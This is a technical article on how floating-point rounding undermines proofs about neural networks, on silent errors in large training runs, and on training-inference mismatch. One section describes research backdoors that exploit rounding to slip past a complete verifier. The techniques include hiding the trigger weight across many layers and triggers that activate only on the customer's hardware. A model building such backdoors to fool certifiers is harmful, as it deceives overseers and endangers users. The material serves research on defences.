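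ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a separate project on functional safety and AI in any industry, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC says it registered the requirements part in May 2024 and closed comments on a committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026. Slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, still described 22440 as a draft in June 2026 and mentioned an appendix on "AI Tool Classification and Qualification".

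That appendix may not help with TensorRT. ELISA's slides discuss the appendix under AI-based tools. BSI, the British standards body, published a scope for the series that includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, which would cover an AI assistant that writes a car's brake software. TensorRT's builder is a conventional program that processes neural networks, so carmakers would probably still have to rate it under Part 8.

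## Proofs about networks that fail on real arithmetic

Running a compiled network on recorded images can expose many faults, but it covers only those images. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a defined region. Such a proof is the kind of evidence EASA has in mind under IMP-06. But most verifiers prove the property for an idealised network that calculates with real numbers, while the inference model rounds almost every result.

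### What a verifier proves

Researchers most often prove robustness around one input. A network is robust at an image, for a small radius ε, if it gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. There are too many such images to test them all. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps and ε is 0.1, each pixel can take up to 51 values, so a 784-pixel image has up to 51⁷⁸⁴ variants.

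A verifier handles this by splitting the problem into cases. In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron is either on or off. For a fixed on-off pattern, the network is a linear formula, and standard optimisation software can find the winning label's smallest lead anywhere in the region. If that lead is positive for every pattern, the property holds. There are 2ⁿ patterns for n neurons, but a good verifier rules out most of them early.

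Given enough time, complete verifiers either prove the property or produce a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers work with looser ranges, so they are faster but sometimes can't decide.

### How a proved margin disappears

Suppose a toy classifier takes one number x and computes two scores:

stop = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

go = 0.5

In real arithmetic, the "stop" score equals x for every x between 0.9 and 1.1, so "stop" leads by at least 0.4. This proof is valid, but in 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + x rounds to 100,000,000. The "stop" score is then 0, and the computer chooses "go" for every input in the range.

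Training would rarely produce anything so extreme, but rounding can also erase a small margin between scores of ordinary size. Near 8, 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000095 apart. If a verifier proves that "stop" never scores below 8.0000003 and "go" never above 8, both limits round to 8, and the label may depend on how the software breaks ties. As with the tolerance for ACAS Xu, a proved margin protects the decision only if it is more than twice the largest error in either score, which most verifiers do not calculate.

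### Searching for violations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that such violations occur in trained networks. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, to resist small changes to an image. They checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and then looked for pairs of images that it had ruled out. In each pair, MIPVerify had to report the first image as robust, the second had to lie within the region verified around the first, and PyTorch had to give the two images different labels.

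They first dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find the image in the surrounding region that was closest to changing label. Finally, they added random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that image, hoping that rounding would change its label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each data set with five of PyTorch's ways of computing a convolution, 320 cases in all, and found violations in 82. Winograd's method accounted for 32 of these and matrix multiplication on the same GPU for eight. EASA lets implementers use Winograd's method if the model stays within tolerance, so an applicant relying on a proof would need to check that the tolerance is smaller than the proved margin.

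The 82 cases don't give a failure rate for ordinary images, because the search dimmed each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness happened to prevent false proofs for them. But when Jia and Rinard designed a network themselves, CROWN reported it as robust, and they found violations with all five implementations.

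Jia and Rinard point out that proving robustness for a slightly larger radius than needed, say 0.1 instead of 0.09999, guarantees nothing against rounding error unless someone has also bounded that error. They add that a malicious designer can scale a network's scores to make a tiny error look large.

### Backdoors in verified networks

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) acted as a malicious supplier and built a neuron that works as a hidden switch. When the switch should be on, the neuron adds 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1. A 64-bit floating-point number can't hold 10¹⁷ + 1 exactly, so the sum is 1 if the 1 is added last and 0 if it is added to 10¹⁷ first. The deployed network added it last and got 1, the correct sum. The optimisation software inside MIPVerify lost the 1, so the verifier wrongly treated the switch as permanently off.

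Zombori and colleagues attached the switch to an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so ordinary tests would never trigger the switch. A verifier should find it easily, since the trigger lies within the permitted radius of 0.1 for every image. The correct adversarial error, the share of test images for which some permitted change produces a wrong label, was therefore 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

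A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the file. The attackers could hide it by spreading it over 50 extra layers, each with a weight slightly more than 2.

They also found a defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel, leaving a remainder far larger than 1. About half the time, this leaves the switch stuck off and harmless. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it. In a test of that second case, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the images. A certifier could approve the altered network instead of the original, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks would survive this defence.

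Later attacks have used the execution environment as the trigger. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes backdoors that activate when the order of summation or the precision changes. The switch above shows how this could work, because it turns on only if the processor adds the 1 last. A supplier could submit a network that behaves correctly on the certifier's machine but misbehaves on the customer's. Even a verifier that models the certifier's machine exactly, including its rounding, would miss the backdoor.

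This makes proofs harder for networks deployed on a GPU, where software may time several kernels and choose the fastest. The applicant would have to either prove the property for every order of addition that those kernels might use, or fix the kernels and prove it for them alone.

### Robustness and the number of bits

With integer arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result, as long as no intermediate sum overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every weight and every input to a layer is a multiple of some fixed step, every exact sum is a multiple of a known spacing. If that spacing is 0.01 and the computing error is at most 0.004, a computed result of 0.373 must come from an exact sum of 0.37, so the software can round the error away.

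Quantisation changes the network, so the proof has to be about the quantised version. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) found that robustness doesn't rise steadily with the number of bits. They begin their explanation by rounding a single number. Rounded to one, two and three binary digits after the point, 5/16 (0.3125) becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. An alarm set to sound above 0.3 would sound for the original number and with one or three digits, but not with two. The researchers also built a network with four hidden neurons that is robust around a chosen input with one or three digits but open to attack with two.

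A proof for a 10-bit network therefore may not hold for the 8-bit version, and vice versa. Giacobbe and colleagues confirmed this on an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons, which they quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. Proofs about the real-number network often led to wrong conclusions about the quantised ones, and more often as the number of bits fell.

Acceptable robustness also took more bits than one would expect from the accuracy scores. In another experiment, a network predicted students' mathematics grades, and the researchers calculated the largest gap it could predict between two students who differed only in gender. The gap widened as they removed bits. A developer who chooses a number format based on average accuracy could miss both effects.

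### Proving properties of the quantised network

To get these results, Giacobbe and colleagues translated every integer operation into a logical formula over bits and gave it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, which in this case would be an attack. The solver took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find an attack. It succeeded only because the researchers wrote each long sum as a balanced tree of additions. When they used a chain of additions instead, the solver timed out on every case above 6 bits.

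Henzinger and colleagues made the method much faster by first calculating the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron can never become positive, the solver can skip the case in which it does. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, the median time for the images each method could solve fell from about 47 minutes to 5 seconds. The new method solved all the cases at the smallest attack radius, but only 55.7% at four times that radius. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it solved 40.9% at the larger radius.

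They also offered a theoretical reason for the slowness. Verifying a real-number ReLU network against linear conditions, such as one score exceeding another, is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying a quantised network is PSPACE-hard when the property may refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably harder problems.

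The result is less relevant to practical networks than it seems. In the proof, a logic problem with 20 "for all" variables becomes a network whose numbers are 2²⁰ (more than a million) bits wide, while chips use 8 bits, or perhaps 16. The problem counts as small because writing down 2²⁰ takes only 21 binary digits.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that the problem is only NP-complete if the network is already quantised, even for properties of individual bits. It is also NP-complete for linear conditions, regardless of when the network is quantised. They attribute the extra difficulty to the language in which properties are expressed. Their results suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because the harder class appears only when properties of individual bits are combined with a bit width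 specified separately from the weights.

In theory, an 8-bit network is not fundamentally harder to verify than a real-number one, but there is a practical obstacle. In real arithmetic, ReLU is a straight line above zero, which linear methods handle well. Rounding turns that line into a series of steps, and linear methods are very inefficient on those.

### Verifying the program code

General-purpose program verifiers can also account for rounding. A tool translates the network into C, adds the input region as an assumption and the required decision as an assertion, and passes the program to a software model checker, which searches for an execution that violates the assertion. For a fixed-point network, the code consists of integer operations. With eight binary digits after the point, a weight of 0.504 becomes 129 and an input of 0.75 becomes 192. The program multiplies them to get 24,768,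 then shifts the result right by eight bits to get 96, which represents 0.375. Real arithmetic would give 0.378. The model checker uses the 96, so its result accounts for the 0.003 difference.

Program verifiers have difficulty scaling to floating-point networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight program verifiers on 912 problems involving such networks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none wrongly, but ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. CBMC answered 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that didn't exist. PeSCo wrongly confirmed ten properties, which is worse because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof may go unnoticed.

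According to Murray, the largest network in that benchmark has about 170,000 parameters. FMIPVerify, a specialised verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding, has been demonstrated on images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Work on networks with one-bit weights, the most extreme quantisation, is at a similar stage. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) tests methods inspired by quantum computing on an MNIST classifier.

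### Comparing the original with its quantised version

A developer who has no list of properties to prove can instead use equivalence checking, which tests whether the original and the quantised network always give the same label. CEG4N is a tool for this. An equivalence checker can also help to choose the number of bits. The developer proposes a format, the checker looks for an input on which the two networks disagree, and any such input becomes a test that the next proposal must pass.

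Calculating each network's output range separately gives a loose limit on how much the outputs can differ. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 0.504 in the original network and by 0.50 after quantisation, and the input lies between 0 and 1. The original output then lies between 0 and 0.504, and the quantised output between 0 and 0.50. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 0.504, because it ignores the fact that both networks receive the same input. Differential verification tracks the difference directly, as 0.004 times the input, and gets a limit of 0.004.

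*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses zonotopes, which describe a set of values by a centre and several shared sources of variation. Variation common to both networks can therefore cancel in the same way.

Murray notes that the differential methods published so far bound the gap between two networks that both run in real arithmetic. They account for the rounding of the weights but not the rounding of each intermediate result, which can matter as much in an 8-bit network.

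### What a sound rounding bound costs

Verifiers can restore the guarantee by calculating how much damage rounding could do and requiring a larger margin. Murray does this for a fast method based on Lipschitz constants. Such a constant, L, limits how quickly the winning label's lead can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is m, the ordinary check is

m > L × ε

With m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the label is safe. The new check subtracts a further term E, which bounds the rounding error at the original input and everywhere else within the radius:

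m − L × ε − E > 0

In the example, the label remains certified if E is 0.1 but not if it is 0.6.

L usually overstates how fast the lead can shrink, which gives the ordinary check some slack. Murray tested whether this slack is enough, using a certifier whose code had been formally proved correct and which itself computes without rounding. For each of three normally trained networks, a search found 30 false certificates at radii of about 0.000002 or less, but none at the usual radii. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect again. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

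A company that trained its own network may reasonably regard this risk as small. One that bought the weights from someone else shouldn't.

The new check rejected all of these false certificates. It also rejects some true ones, and how many depends heavily on the task. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. The last column gives the results when an additional run in 64-bit arithmetic is used to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

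| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bounded, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 and EMNIST-ByClass networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the difference between them. The bound on rounding error grows with the magnitude of the whole input, and CIFAR-10 images have a large magnitude compared with the tiny radius the certifier has to cover.

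The check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after up to about three minutes of preparation per network. ERAN, the only other public tool that Murray found for floating-point networks of this size, lost more verified accuracy when it accounted for rounding. On four of five image networks, it kept between 1.3% and 70% of the accuracy it could verify in real arithmetic, even with a setting that undercounted the rounding.

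At 16 bits, both tools certified nothing. The worst-case error of a long sum grows with the number of terms times the format's relative rounding error, which is 1/2,048 here. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that comes to 1.5, and a bound that allows a 150% error is useless. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make certificates possible again.

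The guarantee also applies only when the network is run in a particular way. Murray ran the models one operation at a time on a conventional processor and avoided TensorFlow, a widely used training framework, because its 32-bit calculations replace extremely small numbers with zero. An extension of the theory covers this rounding to zero, but not yet fused operations or hardware-specific kernels. The plain C code that ACETONE generates for small avionics networks comes close to meeting the theory's assumptions. A TensorRT engine consists largely of fused operations and specialised kernels, so a carmaker couldn't yet use this method to certify one.

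## Undetected errors in large training runs

Compilers and verifiers start from a finished set of weights and can't check whether training produced the right ones. Training a large language model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs and runs for weeks or months. If a GPU fails visibly, engineers restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and lose a few hours at most. A silent error can waste far more time because training continues and the damage accumulates.

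### Ten days of diverging weights

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face and its partners trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs. The model was too big for one GPU, so the team used tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of a layer. The LayerNorm layers, which rescale the values passing between larger layers, make up less than 1% of the weights, so each GPU in a group kept a full copy of them instead. These copies stay identical only if every GPU applies the same update.

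*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the differing updates to a fault in the optimizer of DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs. The optimizer is the code that turns gradients into new weights. Optimizers often clip gradients, shrinking them when their overall size exceeds a limit. DeepSpeed's optimizer clipped the LayerNorm gradients on the first GPU only.

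Suppose a LayerNorm weight is 1, its gradient is 0.4, the learning rate is 0.01, and clipping should divide the gradient by four. The first GPU subtracts 0.001 and gets 0.999. The others subtract 0.004 and get 0.996. (Real optimizers use more complicated rules, but the copies drift apart in the same way.)

The run produced no error message, and its loss, the measure of prediction error that engineers watch during training, looked normal. Each GPU kept using its own copy of the LayerNorm weights, and its slices of the larger layers presumably adapted to that copy. The conflict mattered only when someone merged the slices into one file, which holds only one version of each LayerNorm weight. The merged network, which people would have used, had never run during training. Jiang and colleagues show that accuracy dropped after the merge.

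The developers found the fault after ten days, while investigating something else. By then they had used about 92,000 of the run's roughly one million GPU-hours. The repair time is less clear. In one place the paper gives nine more days for merging the weights, and in another it gives 12 days for diagnosing and resolving the problem. Jiang and colleagues' slides give four days for the diagnosis and fix.

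To measure the harm, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model on eight GPUs. Merging the weights raised the model's perplexity on test data (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 3.3% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.8% after 4,000. Developers could easily attribute an increase of this size to a slightly weaker model rather than to a bug.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains that a DeepSpeed developer wrote the optimizer shortly before the run. The optimizer therefore had none of the service history that DO-330 accepts as evidence. The team also found several other problems that appeared only at the full scale of 48 servers. The article calls the training itself "surprisingly smooth" and doesn't mention the LayerNorm fault.

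### Learning rules from healthy runs

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. User code and the training framework each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8%, and other causes for 4%. The sample is not random, since it leaves out errors that nobody noticed or explained, but it suggests that qualifying the training framework alone would not address many of the causes. For example, one user forgot to clear the gradients between steps, so old gradients kept influencing new updates.

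Loss curves are a poor way to find such errors because they are noisy and a faulty network often keeps improving. When the loss did stop improving during the training of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, seven days passed before a developer noticed.

The team's tool, TrainCheck, looks for broken rules inside the training program instead. It first records healthy sample programs, such as official tutorials, noting which functions they call and how the model changes. It then generates possible rules from five templates, such as "these two values stay equal" or "this function always calls that one", and keeps those that the recordings support. It also works out when each rule applies. For BLOOM, the useful rule was that weights must match across GPUs if the software marks them as not split. Without that condition, the rule would raise an alarm for every split layer.

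The sample program for the rule about equal weights used a different optimizer from BLOOM's. That rule still applied to BLOOM, but rules about which functions the optimizer calls did not. In the reproduced run, the faulty clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck reported it at the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one weight is enough to trigger the equal-weights rule.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step. Detectors that monitored signals such as loss and accuracy caught a total of two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in ten cases and pointed close to it in the other eight. The team also used TrainCheck on open bug reports and found six previously unknown errors.

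The two errors TrainCheck missed were a run that stopped too early and a function that left some weights out of the saved file. The second is a problem for anyone who relies on TrainCheck as evidence, because the file that goes on to conversion can be wrong even when the training was correct.

The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false positive rate stayed below 2% when the rules came from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. In a harder case, they applied rules from a small graph network to a faulty language-model program. Of the 100 violations, 52 pointed to the real fault and 48 were irrelevant, though the researchers say they could dismiss these quickly. One irrelevant rule required a setting to equal 0.5 because it did in the sample.

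TrainCheck usually slowed training by less than 2%, although toy programs took up to 1.6 times as long. The largest test machine had eight GPUs, so the experiments don't show how the tool performs on thousands. It monitors only code written in Python and interferes with PyTorch's compiler. It can't inspect NVIDIA's kernels, which do most of the arithmetic. Because it stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of the numbers, it can detect that two arrays differ but not by how much.

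Checking the model before training starts uses fewer resources but finds fewer errors. *torchtest2* (2026) presents such a tool and reports that it cannot detect 15 of 18 errors in TrainCheck's public collection. Those 15 errors arise in the surrounding code, such as the training loop, the data loading and the communication between GPUs. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, March 2026) still described monitoring in the field as coarse and noisy.

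### Proving that the split model is the same model

Many silent errors come from splitting a model across GPUs. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 such bugs in the training systems Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. These bugs are hard to find by testing because even a correct split changes the rounding by reordering additions. The largest models also can't run on a single GPU to provide a reference result.

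The researchers' tool, TrainVerify, compares two descriptions of a training step. One is the model as a developer would write it for a single, infinitely large device. The other is the execution plan, which lists every calculation and every exchange of data on every GPU. If f is the first and g the second, TrainVerify tries to prove that

g(x) = f(x) for every input x

Suppose a layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and each of two GPUs computes one of the products. The plan must include an exchange that adds the products and gives both GPUs the sum. If the exchange is missing, the first GPU continues with w₁x₁ alone. TrainVerify treats the weights and inputs as symbols, so it can show that the two expressions are not equivalent without running the model. It can then supply numbers for which their values differ.

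A plan for a large model is too big to check all at once. TrainVerify divides it into stages and proves each one separately, since the whole plan is equivalent if every stage is. It also shrinks the arrays, because every entry in a matrix product follows the same formula and a proof for a very small matrix can therefore cover a large one. Lu and colleagues prove that this shortcut is valid for operations that repeat one formula in a regular pattern, and for sums of any length.

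They verified plans for two families of models:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

The verification ran on one large server with conventional processors, so it takes very little computation compared with the training itself. But nnScaler generated these plans for the study, so they are not the ones Meta and DeepSeek used, and the largest DeepSeek plan only approximates the official arrangement.

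Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for the smallest Llama model. TrainVerify caught each of them in under a minute. It found new errors in nnScaler too. In one example, a plan could split a long text into pieces without splitting the matching table of word positions, so the model would treat each piece as the start of a text.

The proof covers only the plan. It assumes that the single-device model is what the developer wanted, and that the kernels and communication libraries do what the plan requires. It doesn't cover how the software manages its memory buffers, or defective chips. It also uses real numbers, so it ignores rounding, as most proofs about trained networks do. Some plans contain deliberate approximations, such as DeepSeek-V3's limit on which servers a piece of text can reach. If users tell TrainVerify to replace these with the exact calculation, the proof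 doesn't cover the approximation that actually runs.

TrainVerify probably wouldn't have caught the BLOOM fault. It represents the optimizer as a simple local update and adds its own version of the gradient-size calculation, so a clipping bug in the real optimizer could go undetected. It also can't directly read programs built on Megatron-LM, such as BLOOM's.

Other tools test for equivalence instead of proving it. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate values in a distributed program with those in a trusted reference, and uses a mathematical bound on rounding error to identify suspicious differences. It shows one buggy run whose loss stayed close to the correct run's for many steps. *Plumbline* (2026) lists a newer version of TTrace, called nnTrace, published at NeurIPS 2026. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) extends formal checking to versions of the same model written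 in different frameworks. This is closer to the move from training to deployment, where both the code and the number of GPUs change.

### Chips that calculate wrongly

Even when the plan is correct, a defective chip can give a wrong result without any signal, a fault called silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from two developers of large models. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, an average of one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Neither figure can include faults that nobody detected.

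Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Some had started to fail only after use in training. The researchers paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of every calculation and confirmed that all the healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

The faults varied between servers and over time. On the worst server, about 2.9% of the output values from one type of layer were wrong on average, while three servers made no errors in that test. Some servers worked correctly for long periods and then produced a burst of errors. Individual values could be wrong by a factor of more than 100, but the effect on the whole gradient was small: the error in any training step on any server was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

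When Ma and colleagues let errors accumulate while training a model from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was almost the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily further from the healthy server's. They drifted at a similar speed on most servers, even though some servers made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly causes a small initial difference, which the training process itself then increases.

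They also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral-7B, to answer multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model from the healthy server scored 90.79%, and most models from faulty servers scored within a percentage point of that. Their answers typically differed from the healthy model's on about 5% of questions. Reshuffling the training data changed 6.7% of answers, so most of these faults had no more effect than a change in data order.

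The exception was one server, where the loss jumped near the end of training and the model scored 0%. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier in training, but their loss recovered.

Checksums built into the matrix multiplications didn't detect the errors reliably. Ma and colleagues suggest repeating some of the work on a spare set of machines at each training step and comparing the gradients, much as Google did with standby machines for Gemini. If 64 groups of GPUs share the training and the spare set checks one group per step, it checks each group once every 64 steps. That should expose a chip that is often wrong, but could miss one that fails in short bursts. The comparison is simplest when healthy machines produce bit-identical results, which many training systems don't guarantee.

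Each model in the study ran entirely on faulty hardware, which exaggerates the effect compared with one bad server among thousands. But the runs were short, and larger models trained for longer may reach a point where a small error causes a jump in the loss.

### When the inference engine helps to train the model

The faults described so far affect training software and the chips it runs on. In reinforcement learning, faults can also affect the serving software. During this stage, which developers use partly to improve reasoning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

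Generating millions of answers is slow, so developers use an inference engine, which is software built to generate text quickly. A separate training engine then calculates how probable each answer was and updates the weights. Both engines hold the same weights, but they compute slightly different probabilities. An inference engine produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while a training engine processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once. The engines also use different kernels and may split the model across GPUs differently. In models that send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different sub-network.

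Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, write π for the training engine's probability and μ for the inference engine's. For an answer y, the mismatch is the ratio

ρ = π(y) / μ(y)

Both probabilities are products over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences can multiply. If the training engine makes each token 0.1% more likely than the inference engine does, ρ for a 1,000-token answer is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. In practice, some differences are in the opposite direction and partly cancel the others.

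The mismatch causes two problems. First, the engine producing the examples follows different probabilities from the engine learning from them, which biases the gradient and can make training unstable or cause it to collapse. Second, training finds the best weights for the training engine, but users get answers from an inference engine, for which other weights might be better. Qi and colleagues call this second problem the deployment gap.

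TrainCheck and TrainVerify are not designed to find this. TrainCheck's fingerprints don't record the size of a difference. TrainVerify's proof would pass because it ignores rounding, and the two engines are identical in real arithmetic.

### Reweighting the answers

A standard remedy for the biased gradient is importance correction, which multiplies each answer's influence by ρ. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The training engine gives each a probability of 0.5, but the inference engine gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Real gaps for a single token are usually much smaller. In 100 samples, A appears about 40 times and B about 60. The correction counts each A as 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 and each B as 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.833, so the weighted totals are about 50 each, matching the training engine's probabilities.

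When answers are long, a few ratios can be so large that a handful of samples dominates the update. Developers therefore set a limit C. Truncated correction reduces any larger ratio to C, while masked correction ignores any answer whose ratio exceeds C. With C = 2, an answer with a ratio of 2.7 would count as 2 under the first method and 0 under the second. Both methods introduce a little bias but make training steadier.

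According to Qi and colleagues, a token-by-token correction by Yao and colleagues keeps training going for longer but doesn't fully stabilise it. A correction for whole answers by Liu and colleagues is more stable but makes learning slow. Both require the training engine to run an extra forward pass on each answer, which Qi and colleagues say adds about 25% to the compute used in training. That figure seems to be a share of the new total. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training originally takes three units and the extra pass adds one, an increase of a third.

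Neither correction closes the deployment gap, because both still aim for the training engine's probabilities.

### Returning to an older number format

Qi and colleagues trace the mismatch mainly to bfloat16 (BF16), the 16-bit number format that most large training runs use. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format whose spacing is eight times as fine.

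Suppose one engine computes 1.0038 and the other 1.0040 before rounding. BF16 rounds the first down to 1 and the second up to 1.0078, which makes the difference nearly 40 times larger. FP16 rounds both to 1.0039, which removes the difference. FP16 won't help with every pair of numbers, but it keeps rounding differences smaller.

When Qi and colleagues used FP16 in both engines, the mismatch almost disappeared. They report more stable training, faster learning and better results across several training methods, model families and two software frameworks, without any importance correction. The change takes a few lines of code. Earlier attempts to fix the problem in the software were less successful. Computing only the model's last layer in 32 bits didn't prevent collapse. Matching the two engines by hand gave promising results, but took expert work that may not transfer to other models. Batch-invariant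 kernels make one engine's results repeatable but slow it down somewhat, and they don't by themselves make two engines produce matching results.

This reverses a lesson from BLOOM. Hugging Face's team spent months trying to train a 104-billion-weight model in FP16, but the training kept failing, and they concluded that large models shouldn't be trained in that format. FP16's largest number is about 65,500, so 256 × 256 is too big. BF16 covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers. Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less in reinforcement learning because the size of the model's values has already settled by then.

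FP16 also requires loss scaling. A gradient of 0.00000001 would round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor, such as 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update. Errors in this scaling can also go undetected. Tanaka's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* corrected a DeepSpeed fault in which one BF16 configuration divided the gradients by 65,536 even though the loss had not been multiplied. The same configuration failed to clear old gradients between steps.

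Researchers still disagree about why the mismatch makes training fail. *Defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in TRL*, a follow-up study, attributes the failure to an interaction with clipping in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. PPO compares a token's probability before and after an update and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit. Numerical error could presumably push the measured change past that limit when the model has barely changed. If so, changing how the software calculates the comparison might also help, and FP16 would be only one of several solutions.

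FP16 can't correct an ordinary bug, such as an incorrect kernel in the inference engine. It also closes the deployment gap only for the engine and format used in training. Moving the model later to 8-bit arithmetic or another chip creates a new gap.

### Whether a good final score is enough

A developer might argue that undetected errors don't matter if the finished model does well in its final evaluation. The results from the faulty servers support this view. Most of those models were as good as a model trained on the same data in a different order, and a simple test would have exposed the one that scored 0%. Training runs don't need to produce identical weights, so it is hard to call a model defective just because a chip error changed its weights.

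A score is less useful for detecting errors that make a model slightly worse. Nobody knows what BLOOM, or any model of that size, would have scored after a run without errors, and repeating a million-GPU-hour run is rarely practical. In the small reproduction of the BLOOM fault, the researchers could see the damage because they could compare the model before and after merging.

Evaluation code can also be faulty. Dropout is meant only for training, but one of the 20 errors in the TrainCheck study left it on during evaluation, so the scores changed from run to run.

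Tests of BLOOM during training would have looked normal because they used the separate, mismatched copies. Only a test of the merged model could reveal the fault, and a developer who waited until the end of training to run one would have learned of the fault after three and a half months instead of ten days. The final evaluation should therefore use the version of the model that people will use, with the inference engine that will serve it.

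Similar test scores can hide differences that affect later training. Qi and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, in three number formats. It scored 29.90% in BF16, 30.94% in FP16 and 28.44% in FP32, with no clear advantage for greater precision. These scores gave no reason to avoid BF16, although it made further training unstable.

The no-credit option under EASA's LM-03 is harder to use for a general-purpose language model than for a runway detector, because the deployed language model has many more behaviours to test.

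## Anthropic's three serving faults of 2025

A developer can train and test a language model correctly and still give users worse replies than the test results suggest. The cause may lie in the serving stack, which is everything between a user's request and the model's reply: routing, prompt formatting, kernels, the software that picks each token, and the hardware. In August and September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three overlapping serving faults while the model weights stayed the same.

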